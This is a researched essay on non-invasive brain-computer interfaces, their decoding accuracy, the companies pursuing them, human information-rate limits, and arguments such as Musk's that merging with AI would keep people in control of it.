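Most healthy people would not want Neuralink's implant even if they could get it. Harrison's survey found some public interest in procedures to improve the senses, but he was not asking about brain surgery. Merging a large part of humanity with machines would therefore require devices that work from outside the brain, and preferably from outside the head. Vinod Khosla, an investor in Sabi, a company developing a brain-reading hat, agrees. In *Typing with your brain might soon be as simple*, Jacobs quotes him as saying that if a billion people are to use such an interface every day, "it can't be invasive".

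The difficulty is that bone and distance hide most of the activity that Casey Harrell's decoder relies on. What remains depends on the method.

### Electric and magnetic signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. A single neuron's signal is far too weak to detect there, so the electrodes pick up only the combined currents of many thousands of parallel neurons that are active together. The skull blurs these signals. Bone conducts electricity poorly, so the current spreads sideways before it gets through, and each electrode records a mixture from several centimetres of cortex. Blinking or clenching the jaw produces larger voltages than the brain does.

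EEG systems can work around the blur by detecting a single large response at a known time. About 300 milliseconds after people see something they are watching for, their EEG shows a bump called the P300. A P300 speller displays a grid of letters and flashes its rows and columns in turn, and the flashes that produce the bump show which letter the user wants. This works but is slow. Shore News Network's *Rutgers Engineers Build AI System That Turns Brain Signals Into Words* describes a version in which a language model adds whole words and phrases to the grid. Healthy volunteers communicated nearly twice as fast with it as with ordinary word prediction, and in some tests almost three times as fast. As with Bradford Smith's chat application, the extra speed comes from the language model, and the EEG shows only which item the user is attending to.

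Electric currents also create magnetic fields, which pass through bone almost unchanged. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures these fields with a helmet-shaped scanner and gives a sharper signal than EEG. But the fields are several hundred million times weaker than the Earth's, so the scanner needs a magnetically shielded room. Gadget Review's *Meta’s New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy* puts the price at $2 million and the weight at half a ton. Conventional sensors also need liquid helium cooling. Newer ones do not and could fit into a wearable helmet, though the wearer would still need shielding from outside fields.

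Sabi hopes to overcome the blur of EEG by using more sensors. Its beanie is supposed to contain 70,000 to 100,000, whereas conventional systems have between a dozen and a few hundred. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that the blur of EEG and MEG is fundamental and that even millions of sensors would not remove it. The company is promoting a rival method, but the physics seems to support its argument. The skull mixes the signals before they reach any sensor, so two electrodes a millimetre apart record almost the same voltage.

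### Blood flow and sound

Brain scanners can get round this problem by tracking blood flow, which increases around neurons that are working harder. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can locate these changes to within a few millimetres. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* describes a technique called "mind captioning", which uses fMRI to generate sentences about what a person is seeing or imagining. But blood flow responds slowly. According to *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024), all the words a person hears over several seconds affect each fMRI image, so they are hard to separate. An MRI scanner is also far too large to wear.

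Functional ultrasound also tracks blood, but with much smaller equipment than fMRI. A probe sends out pulses of sound, red blood cells scatter them, and a computer uses the echoes to map blood volume. The delay is the same as in fMRI because blood volume peaks several seconds after the neurons fire, by which time an ordinary speaker has said about ten words. Ultrasound is therefore better suited to detecting an intention that lasts a few seconds. In 2021 a team at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) used it to predict which way a monkey was about to move its eyes or its hand.

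The researchers had removed part of the monkeys' skulls, which avoided the hardest problem, getting sound through bone. Fine detail requires short wavelengths. Sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,500 metres a second, so a wavelength of 0.1 millimetres requires a frequency of 15 megahertz, and bone absorbs nearly all sound at that frequency. Much more gets through at 0.5 megahertz, but the wavelength is then 3 millimetres. The skull's uneven thickness also distorts the waves.

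In June 2026 Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, made with ultrasound through an intact skull. The method uses microbubbles in the blood, which scatter sound much more strongly than blood cells do. Software locates individual bubbles and combines many of their positions to give finer detail than the wavelength alone would allow. The image maps where the vessels run, but an interface would also have to show how blood flow changes from moment to moment as a person thinks. Bridge Neurotech, another company that wants to read the brain with ultrasound, has raised $13.5 million and will license chips from the scanner maker Butterfly Network, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*.

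Ultrasound can also change brain activity. Several emitters send pulses timed to arrive together at one point, where the pressure makes neurons more or less active. Researchers still disagree about how this happens, and some early results in animals arose partly because the animals could hear the pulses. At high power, the same technique destroys tissue, and hospitals use it to treat severe tremor without opening the skull. At low power, it could in principle send information into the brain. But the frequencies that pass through bone give a focus roughly 3 millimetres across or larger, and a piece of cortex that size contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Such a beam might dull pain or shift a mood, but it could not create the many separate signals that make up a picture.

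Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor, works on proteins that might help with both the delay and the coarse focus. Biologists have long given animals' neurons genes for proteins that light up when the cell fires, but light does not travel far through tissue. Shapiro's laboratory develops equivalents for ultrasound. These include gas vesicles, hollow protein shells that some microbes use to float, which scatter sound strongly. If the echo from such a protein changed whenever its neuron fired, ultrasound could detect the firing directly instead of through the slower change in blood flow. Other proteins make neurons respond to ultrasound. Researchers have put a gene for a pressure-sensitive channel into neurons in mice, so that a pulse activates mainly those cells.

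For a human user, this would mean genetically altering neurons across much of the brain. Unlike a headset, which can be taken off, the new gene would probably stay, so a link made without surgery may still be irreversible.

### Typing in a scanner

The most accurate decoding of whole sentences without surgery comes from Brain2Qwerty, a project at Meta. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), which describes the first version, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues recorded 35 healthy Spanish speakers with EEG or MEG for about an hour each. Participants read a sentence one word at a time, remembered it, and typed it without seeing the letters. The keyboard had silver springs because ordinary ones would have disturbed the scanner. The decoder predicted the character for each keystroke from half a second of signal, then refined its predictions using the rest of the sentence. A language model trained on Spanish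 Wikipedia corrected the spelling.

The researchers measured the character error rate, which is the number of letters that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the decoded sentence, divided by the sentence's length. It averaged 67 percent with EEG and 32 percent with MEG, with 19 percent for the best MEG participant. In the later version in *Nature Neuroscience*, the MEG average was 29 percent, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*.

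When the decoder got a letter wrong, it tended to choose a neighbouring key. As Lévy and colleagues acknowledge, this suggests that it was mainly detecting finger movements rather than the meaning of the sentence. The language model could also correct many errors. When one participant typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", the system produced the intended sentence, "El beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks).

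The second version came out in June 2026, in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded nine people with MEG for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The new decoder does not need the timing of each keystroke. It turns the continuous signal into characters, groups these into words, and passes both to a large language model that the researchers trained further on the brain data. On average, 39 percent of the words were wrong.

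The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that the best participant had a word error rate of 22 percent. For that person, 28 percent of sentences came out perfectly and 47 percent had at most one wrong word (Meta's announcement says "more than half"). The language model got more words right than the first version's simpler spelling correction but fewer letters, with a character error rate of 31 percent compared with 26 percent. When the signal is weak, the language model tends to produce a fluent sentence that has little to do with what the person typed. For instance, "cars are not allowed on this road" became "had she not fallen down the stairs".

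Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares its word accuracy of 61 percent with 8 percent for other methods that avoid surgery. The older correction method, applied to the same new recordings, is a more informative comparison, and it got 57 percent of words right. The large language model therefore added only about four percentage points, and most of the progress seems to have come from more and better data.

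More recordings would probably help further. *Text Without Typing* reports that the error rate of the part of the system that reads characters fell from about 50 percent after training on 20 hours of data to about 25 percent after 90 hours. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of data. If character errors kept following that trend, they would reach zero at about 400 hours. That is impossible with a noisy signal, so improvement must eventually slow, but nobody knows at what point. Training on all participants' data instead of one person's also helped, lowering the median participant's word error rate from 66.5 percent to 47.8 percent in one comparison.

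Implants remain far more accurate. The faster participant in the BrainGate2 typing study, who was paralysed, got about one word in 60 wrong, compared with two in five for Brain2Qwerty's healthy volunteers, who had the advantage of actually moving their fingers. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) notes that the people who most need the technology cannot type, and that the system produces text only after the typing has ended. Meta nevertheless calls the pipeline "capable of real-time sentence decoding". Jean-Rémi King, who leads the research, was more cautious about the first version. "Our effort is not at all towards products," he said, according to Gadget Review.

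### Decoding words that people hear

A device that read silent thoughts could not rely on finger movements. Many laboratories therefore work on decoding speech that a person hears, which produces stronger and better-timed signals than inner speech. So far this has proved much harder than decoding typing. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions an attempt to reconstruct heard sentences that got 65.8 percent of characters wrong, despite using ten hours of MEG per participant, the same amount as Brain2Qwerty's second version. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) gives 88 percent as the lowest word error rate previously reported for whole sentences.

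Some of the apparent progress was also illusory. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) examined an influential method that takes three seconds of MEG from the start of each word and decodes all the words of a sentence together. Because most words last much less than three seconds, neighbouring extracts overlap. A neural network can match the overlapping parts to work out how much time passed between the starts of two words, and so roughly how long the first one was. This helps a great deal in guessing the word, since "the" is much shorter than "yesterday".

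To test whether the network was doing this, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that contained no brain activity but overlapped in the same way. The network chose correctly among the fifty most common words 22.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.3 percent for real MEG. When it had to decode each word separately, so that it could not use the overlap, accuracy with real MEG fell to 9.5 percent. That is well above the 2 percent expected from guessing, so the recordings contain information about the words, but less than the earlier results implied. Brain2Qwerty's first version largely passed the same check, and the second does not use separate extracts for each keystroke.

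Jayalath and Parker Jones then built a decoder without the shortcut and tested it on short messages that a patient might need, such as requests for water. They limited it to 92 words and assembled each test sentence from recordings of the individual words. A language model that received no brain data got 73.8 percent of the words wrong, and the decoder alone got 74.3 percent wrong. Together they got 36.6 percent wrong, because the language model was good at small connecting words while the brain data helped with verbs. That result required five recordings of every word, and with one recording the error rate was 65.6 percent.

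All the brain data in that test came from a single person, who had listened to about 80 hours of speech in a scanner. *LibriBrain100* (2026), which introduced the recordings, calls that much data per user impractical, so it adds about 40 minutes of recordings from each of 32 other people. It reports that training a decoder on other people's data can partly make up for having little from the user. Progress since then has been steady but modest. In *MEG2text* (November 2026), Yang and Duan reported that their system placed the word a person had heard among its top ten guesses, out of fifty candidates, 64 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so 20 percent of the time.

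### What the companies have shown

Merge Labs has the most money and the longest time horizon. It emerged in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* cites a reported valuation of about $850 million. Altman co-founded Merge Labs and sits on its board, so he has an interest on both sides of OpenAI's investment. The scientific founders include Shapiro, along with Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who previously ran Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that developed ultrasound interfaces. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* explains the investment by saying that people could use AI more naturally if they could express their intentions more directly.

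Merge Labs plans to combine ultrasound with proteins of the kind that Shapiro's laboratory develops. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the first device might sit on the dura, as Neuracle's NEO does, and so would still require surgery. An external device might follow "one day". Merge Labs has not said how it would get the proteins into neurons. Gene therapy is the obvious candidate, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough of it for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, concedes that there is "still a lot of scientific risk". The company says it thinks about the work "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), which should count against any suggestion that it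 is about to make a merger possible.

The startup Subsense wants users to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company introduced the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an adviser at an event in September, where it showed a non-working mock-up of the cap (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. It would have to show that enough particles reach the right parts of the brain, that their signals are strong enough to detect from outside, and that they do no harm if they stay there.

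The Chinese company Gestala has a more modest first goal, which is to treat chronic pain with focused ultrasound. It plans to target a brain region that affects how unpleasant pain feels, starting with a machine for clinics. A broad beam may be enough, because the treatment only has to change the region's general activity, not send a message. Gestala also hopes to read the brain with ultrasound eventually, but success in treating pain would be little evidence that it can.

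Sabi and Conduit promise to turn thoughts into text much sooner. Sabi says it has collected 100,000 hours of brain data from 100 volunteers. It aims for about 30 words a minute at first, and New Atlas' *This mind-reading beanie could make keyboards obsolete* gives the planned release date as the end of 2026. A typing speed means little without an error rate, and about two thirds of the characters were wrong in Meta's best published EEG result.

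Conduit's plans are the most ambitious. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to join the company. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes how she expects the technology to develop. In her scenario for 2027, she wears a headband while looking at an AI agent's work, and every ten seconds the system turns her vague reactions into instructions for the agent. By 2030, AI models receive her encoded thoughts directly rather than as text, and Conduit has begun work on implants and on writing to the brain. By 2035, the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb". She calls these scenarios optimistic but highly plausible.

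Her evidence is that Conduit's predictions get closer in meaning to what people wrote as the data grows, again in a straight line against the logarithm of hours. Conduit has not disclosed its hardware. The trend may be real, but closeness in meaning is a lenient measure, because a model that has learned what people usually write about can score fairly well with little information from the brain. Conduit could address this doubt by publishing the same score for artificial signals, as Jayalath and Parker Jones did.

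What the volunteers were doing also matters, because Bashkansky says the model learns from a person's activity at the time, such as the text they wrote. If they typed it, the headband may have picked up activity from the motor cortex and the muscles, as Brain2Qwerty mostly did. In her scenario, however, the system also picks up a passing thought while she is making coffee. Nobody can label such a thought the way a keyboard labels a keystroke, so Conduit would have to show that a decoder trained on writing still works when the user is not writing.

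## Would a direct link make a healthy person faster or smarter?

Conduit wants to sell its headband to people who can already type and speak. The argument is that people think faster than they can type or talk, so a direct link to a computer would remove the bottleneck. Elon Musk justifies Neuralink partly in this way. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) calls the strong form of this argument a myth. The strong form assumes that if an interface records a thousand times more signals, its user will express a thousand times more meaning.

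Researchers can partly answer this question with arithmetic, because they have measured how much information people send with their hands and voices. They also have some evidence about whether the brain has much more to send.

### How much information is in a sentence?

Throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person sends or receives useful information through an interface. Because English is predictable, a keystroke conveys far less information than it would if every key were equally likely. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next letter of a text and concluded from their success that each character carries only about 1 bit.

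An English word takes up about six characters, counting the space, and each character carries about one bit of information, so dividing words per minute by ten gives bits per second. Someone who types 40 words a minute sends about 4 bits per second. Casey Harrell averages 56 words a minute through his speech implant, or about 5.6 bits per second, and speech at 150 words a minute carries about 15.

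Harrell gained enormously because his head-controlled mouse had given him only 0.6 bits per second. A healthy typist who switched to an implant like his would gain 1.6 bits per second and make more mistakes. The same typist could reach 15 bits per second with dictation software. The complaint about slow fingers is fair for typing, but most people can already enter text faster by speaking and often choose not to.

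### Where does 39 bits per second come from?

Another estimate for speech is much higher. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, compared 17 languages and found that speakers of all of them convey about 39 bits per second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the researchers estimated how hard it is to predict the next syllable, which ranged from 5 bits in some languages to 8 in others, and multiplied this by the number of syllables per second. Speakers of languages with less information in each syllable talk faster. Conveying 39 bits per second takes nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, and about five at 8 bits each.

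The result is higher than 15 because the method takes little account of context. In the sentence "The museum is on 53rd Street," a calculation based on which syllables tend to follow which others gives "Street" several bits, although a listener who knows New York could almost certainly predict the word. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) compares the 39 bits per second, which it describes as a phonetic measure, with an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo of about 13 at the level of words, which is close to the figure from Shannon's one bit per character.

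Both methods are legitimate, but their results can't be compared with each other. Comparing speech at 39 bits per second with typing at 4 bits per second makes speech look ten times as fast, but at 150 words a minute against 40, it is less than four times as fast.

### Ten bits per second

The most influential argument against the bottleneck claim comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024). They collected measurements of human performance from almost a century of research and competitive games, and concluded that people act, perceive and remember at about 10 bits per second, whichever channel they use.

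Their method is to take a task, count the different actions that would change its result, and measure how quickly a person chooses among them. For a typist, hitting a different key counts, but yawning or holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, which is ten letters a second at five letters a word. At about one bit per letter, that is 10 bits per second, or 12 if spaces are counted. Typists depend on the predictability of English to go this fast, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters.

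The typist's fingers may not be the main limit on speed. To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The competitor studies the cube, puts on the blindfold and solves it from memory. In a record attempt of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5. A cube has some 43 quintillion possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second during the inspection. Competitors tend to divide their time about equally between looking and turning, but turning should take far longer if hands were much slower than the mind.

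Memory contests rule out another explanation, that the cube solver is limited by having to hold the pattern in short-term memory for only a few seconds. In Speed Cards, contestants memorise a shuffled pack and begin to recall it five minutes after first seeing it, and their rate is still within a factor of two of 10 bits per second.

| Task | What Zheng and Meister counted | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
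| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Choices among two to ten lamps | About 5 |
| Typing English | 10 letters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Playing StarCraft at the height of battle | 1,000 actions a minute, at most 1 bit each | 16.7 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
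| Reading English | 28 to 45 letters a second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | Pictures seen for half a second | 30–50 |

Their calculation for the computer game Tetris seems to contain a mistake. They allow 36 possible placements for each piece and three or four pieces a second, and arrive at about 7 bits per second. Choosing among 36 equally likely placements takes 5.2 bits, so the rate should be between 16 and 21 bits per second. They appear to have multiplied 36 by the number of pieces per second before taking the logarithm. The corrected figure is an upper limit, since good players do not consider all placements equally likely, and it is still within the range of the other tasks.

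The senses take in far more than this. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at about 1.6 billion bits per second. They cannot explain why so little of it affects behaviour, but they suspect it has to do with people doing one thing at a time. People who face two tasks at once have to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. In their view, the feeling of having a much richer inner life than one can express is an illusion. A person could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second and mistakes this for having them all. They predict that a healthy user of a Neuralink implant would communicate at about 10 bits per second and that a telephone would work just as well.

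### How firm is the limit?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate leaves out the signals people use without noticing, such as those for standing, walking or recovering from a trip. Counting those would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told Zimmer (2024), who covered the work for The New York Times. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, cites the reply as an example of how the original claim upsets people, and accepts the contrast between fast senses and slow behaviour.

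Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes the Connexus implant, has a commercial reason to defend interfaces with many channels. Yet in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he concedes that the body could express far more than people choose to express with it. Describing a person's posture with 14 joint groups, ten positions for each and ten updates a second would take about 465 bits per second. If Zheng and Meister are right, he writes, the limit is in the mind rather than the body.

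Angle defends his product by arguing that a slow message can still need a detailed recording. A speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate, although the plate holds only a few characters. This is a good answer to the objection that 10 bits per second makes 1,000 electrodes pointless. But it does not show that the electrodes would make a healthy person faster, because recording a message in more detail does not speed up the message.

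He also argues that people want more from their bodies than getting tasks done. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop if they see a cat and the right hoop if they see a dog. The decision takes one bit of information. A voice could announce "It's a cat", the player could answer "Left", and a robot could throw the ball, but nobody would pay to play that version. Implants might therefore enrich a healthy person's experience, for example by adding a new sense, without making them think faster.

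The most important objection, which Jiang raises, is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and equipment, so they cannot exclude a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. The blindfolded cube solvers only weaken this objection, because they too took in the pattern through their eyes and reported it with their hands. Jiang doubts that such a stream would be much faster, since the brain evolved to control a body. Mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume but keep very similar rhythms, possibly because muscles in all mammals contract on a similar timescale. This is only a suggestion, and Jiang leaves the size of any hidden stream for experiments to determine.

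Another, simpler reason to be careful with the number 10 is that the rates in the table differ by a factor of ten. Zheng and Meister can ignore this spread because they want to explain a hundred-millionfold gap between the senses and behaviour, but it matters to anyone thinking of buying an interface. The data don't rule out a threefold increase in writing speed, which a writer would be delighted to have, but they make a thousandfold gain very unlikely.

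### Bostrom's case against implants for the healthy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers brain-computer interfaces as one of several ways that something far more intelligent than present humans might arise, and he thinks this one is unlikely to work.

He begins with the risks of surgery. Implants can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain stimulation did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency and verbal memory. A patient with a severe tremor may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person has much more to lose. This objection is the most likely to weaken as electrodes improve and companies develop devices that stay outside the skull.

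Bostrom argues that a healthy person can get most of the benefit of a direct link from a computer outside the body. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. An external computer is also easier to upgrade. Clark and Chalmers describe Tetris players who saved about 700 milliseconds, without surgery, by pressing a button to turn a shape instead of turning it in their imagination. Even an instantaneous implant could save them only the remaining 300 milliseconds.

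Bostrom's third point is that thinking depends less on how fast data reach the brain than on how fast the brain can understand them. Reading supports this. Zheng and Meister mention that speed readers can get through 700 words a minute, but with some loss of comprehension. Their eyes take in the words quickly enough, but understanding them takes longer. Someone who received a textbook by cable in a second would still have to study it. To remove this limit, Bostrom writes, one would have to upgrade nearly the whole brain, and anyone who could build such a replacement could run it as an artificial intelligence without putting it in a skull.

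Finally, he considers sending ideas from one brain to another without words. Computers can exchange files because they use common formats, but brains have no common format for ideas, since each develops its own representations from its own experience. People can still communicate because language gives them shared symbols, from which each listener reconstructs the meaning.

The last objection is strong against simply copying signals from one brain to another, but weaker against translating them. Decoders already learn one person's signals from examples, and software could in principle learn a second person's too and convert between them. The software would then have to write the result into the second brain, which nobody can do for anything as complex as an idea. Until somebody can, the second person will have to receive the idea as words or pictures, much as they do now.

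In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav points out that Bostrom's chapter concerns a route to superintelligence. An interface that doesn't lead to superintelligence could still be worth having. Bostrom's arguments do not rule out a device that makes an ordinary working day 20 percent more productive.

### What might a direct link add?

A direct link could reduce delay, the time before a single action takes effect. An interface can improve delay without improving throughput, the amount of information it carries per second, and vice versa. Activity in the motor cortex begins roughly a tenth of a second before the hand moves, so a fast decoder could act slightly before the fingers. That might win a computer game or prevent a car crash, but it would hardly help someone who spends half a minute deciding what to write. Present speech decoders, including Harrell's, also have a longer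 delay than a healthy voice.

Hands-free use would help surgeons, mechanics and anyone carrying a child. Voice commands already provide much of this benefit, but a silent interface would work better in noisy places or when the user wants privacy. It would still take up the user's attention. If people can pursue only one line of thought at a time, a cook who dictates an email in her head may still let the food burn.

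The most interesting possibility is sending intentions before they become words. Bashkansky, the researcher who joined Conduit, compares brain signals to GPS in a city, where the signal alone is too noisy to locate a car but works well when combined with a map and a planned route. In her comparison, the map is the language model and its information about what the user is doing. The system might then relabel a badly labelled chart after detecting only the user's brief annoyance at it.

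An AI system that predicts the user's instructions could save a lot of time without exceeding the limit of 10 bits per second. An instruction of 20 words contains about 120 bits and takes 30 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. If the system can narrow the likely instructions down to eight, the user has to supply only 3 bits, and the other 117 come from the software's knowledge of the situation.

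Guesses have to be checked, however. Jiang points out that a word can be active in the brain's language system without being the one the person decides to say, and that people prepare actions and then cancel them. A decoder that reads deeper into the brain will find more of these rejected candidates, so the user has more to confirm or refuse. Suppose that checking a guess takes 3 seconds and that the user types the instruction in 30 seconds whenever the guess is wrong. The average time is then:

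time per instruction = 3 + (1 − p) × 30 seconds

Here p is the probability that the guess is right. The system saves time if p exceeds 10 percent. But an AI system can also guess without brain data, from the open document and the position of the mouse. If it is right half the time, an instruction takes 18 seconds on average. If adding brain signals raises this to 70 percent, an instruction takes 12 seconds. The user then saves 18 seconds over typing, but the headband accounts for only 6 of them. Bashkansky's scenario avoids the 3 seconds of checking by sending each decoded thought automatically, so the user finds out about mistakes only after the AI has acted on them.

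More working memory would change how people think. People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, traditionally seven plus or minus two, and niplav suggests that an interface might raise this to eleven plus or minus two. niplav also hopes an interface could let people look up facts during a conversation, improve their long-term memory, and hand simple mental tasks to a computer. A phone or a sheet of paper does some of these jobs quite well, but paper is a poor substitute for working memory because a person has to read two written ideas back into mind to compare them.

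An implant that enlarged working memory would therefore avoid Bostrom's objection that an external computer can do the same job. It would also be much harder to build than a faster keyboard, because it would have to hold a pattern of brain activity that the brain would otherwise lose and return it in a form the brain could use. The nearest existing device, the hippocampal memory prosthesis, helps some patients remember pictures, and it helps most where memory is already impaired. Pinning one's hopes on such an implant also means giving up the original claim, because the implant would address the size of the workspace rather than the speed of the connection.

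### As fast as a mouse

Neuralink says that several of its users have exceeded 8 to 10 bits per second, the range it considers typical of a healthy person using a mouse. That would be an excellent result for someone who cannot move their hands. It does not show enhancement, because a healthy person who switched from a mouse to an equally fast implant would undergo brain surgery without gaining any speed.

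The benchmark depends on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits per second for the mouse and less than 0.5 for Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery. That study based its scores on each target's distance and size, while Neuralink uses a grid of squares, so these figures don't show that an implant has beaten the mouse. A fair comparison would give both groups the same grid and the same amount of practice, and report every participant's score.

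Even if an implant clearly won, we would learn little about whether it helps people think. In these tests, the screen shows the target and the participant only has to reach it. If an implant scored 20 bits per second, we could conclude that muscles slow people down when they point at things, which is plausible. Writing and planning also require a person to decide what to say or do.

An analyst who takes three hours to write a 1,000-word report, typing at 40 words a minute, spends 25 minutes of that time typing. She spends the rest reading, checking and working out what to say. At 150 words a minute, entering the words would take less than 7 minutes and the whole job about 2 hours and 42 minutes, a saving of 10 percent. If the words appeared the instant she thought of them, the saving would be 14 percent. Dictation software already offers roughly 150 words a minute, and most analysts still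 type.

A faster way to give instructions may help someone who directs AI agents all day more, because the agents do the reading and drafting and the person mostly issues instructions. But the person also has to read what the agents produce, and a device that only records brain activity doesn't speed that up.

### An experiment on healthy people

A useful trial would measure the effect of the brain interface separately from that of its software. Healthy volunteers would do demanding work, such as finding faults in unfamiliar programs or analysing documents they had never seen. They would all wear the interface and have a keyboard, a mouse, dictation and the same AI assistant. In a randomly chosen half of the sessions, the interface would secretly send the assistant brain signals recorded on another day instead of live ones. Judges would mark the results without knowing which signals had been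 used. Any difference in good work per hour between the two kinds of session would then come from the volunteer's present brain activity. The deception would fail if the interface controlled a cursor, because users would notice that it ignored them, but it could work for the half-formed reactions that Conduit hopes to decode.

A second test could look for the hidden stream of thought. Each volunteer would read a short, unfamiliar story and then convey it to someone else as fast as possible, sometimes by speaking and sometimes through the interface. The researchers would count the correct details that arrived per minute and subtract those that a language model could have predicted. If Zheng and Meister are right, the rate through the interface should level off near the speed of speech, however many channels it has. If volunteers reliably conveyed three times as much through the interface as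 by speaking, with no more errors, the bottleneck claim would be right.

A test of whether people had become smarter needs a generous time limit, so that saving a few seconds on each instruction makes no difference. If volunteers solved harder problems with the interface on than with the dummy signals, they would have gained something other than speed. Testing them again after several months with the device switched off would show whether the improvement depended on it.

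Brain surgery on healthy people would be hard to justify for this purpose at present, so the trial would have to start with headsets. Their signals may be too poor to reveal a benefit that an implant could deliver. Epilepsy patients who have temporary electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures could provide some of the missing evidence. They can speak and use their hands, so each of them could try the same task by voice, by keyboard and through the electrodes. However, they have only days to practise, and doctors choose where the electrodes go for medical reasons. A negative result from either group would therefore be weaker evidence than a positive one.

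## Would merging with AI keep people in control of it?

The best-known advocates of merger argue that people who join themselves to AI are less likely to lose control of it. This hope predates the companies that now pursue it. In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended "a direct connection between brain and computer", so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence instead of opposing it. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) thought Hawking was essentially right about how fast machine intelligence was growing.

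In this section, people control an AI if their choice prevails whenever they and the AI would choose differently. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Trent McConaghy have argued that merger would help people survive the arrival of superintelligence on favorable terms, though they do not all mean the same degree of merger.

### Musk's third layer

Musk explained his version to the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017). It starts from a simplified picture of the mind, in which the limbic system produces urges such as hunger and fear, and the cortex plans and reasons. An AI system that a person reached through an implant would be a third layer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

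1. AI will greatly surpass human intelligence, and nobody can stop people from building it.
2. If such AIs are separate from people, nobody can be sure that their goals are compatible with human interests.
3. How tightly a person and an AI are joined depends on how fast they can communicate.
4. With a fast enough link, the AI would be part of the person, and would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system.
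5. If billions of people had such a link, they would decide about the future together, and no small group could monopolise AI.

Musk concludes that people need a fast brain-computer link before anyone makes much progress on superintelligence. He means the closest kind of merger, in which a person and an AI become a single agent. He told Urban that people who do not merge will be left behind like pets, and that "a house cat's a good outcome".

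Urban found the idea hard to hold on to. He kept picturing an AI speaking in his head, which would still be someone else. One night he felt he had grasped it, but the next day he could not explain it to a friend. He also asked Musk whether a link would be enough, given how much faster computers think. Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". That is not enough to support Musk's conclusion, because if AI systems improve faster than brain links do, people with the newest link could still fall further behind every year.

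A fast link between a person and an AI is also unlikely to make them a single agent. Musk says the user would think "I got it" when the AI solved a problem, but that feeling of ownership is poor evidence of control, since a good salesman can also make customers feel that a purchase was their own idea.

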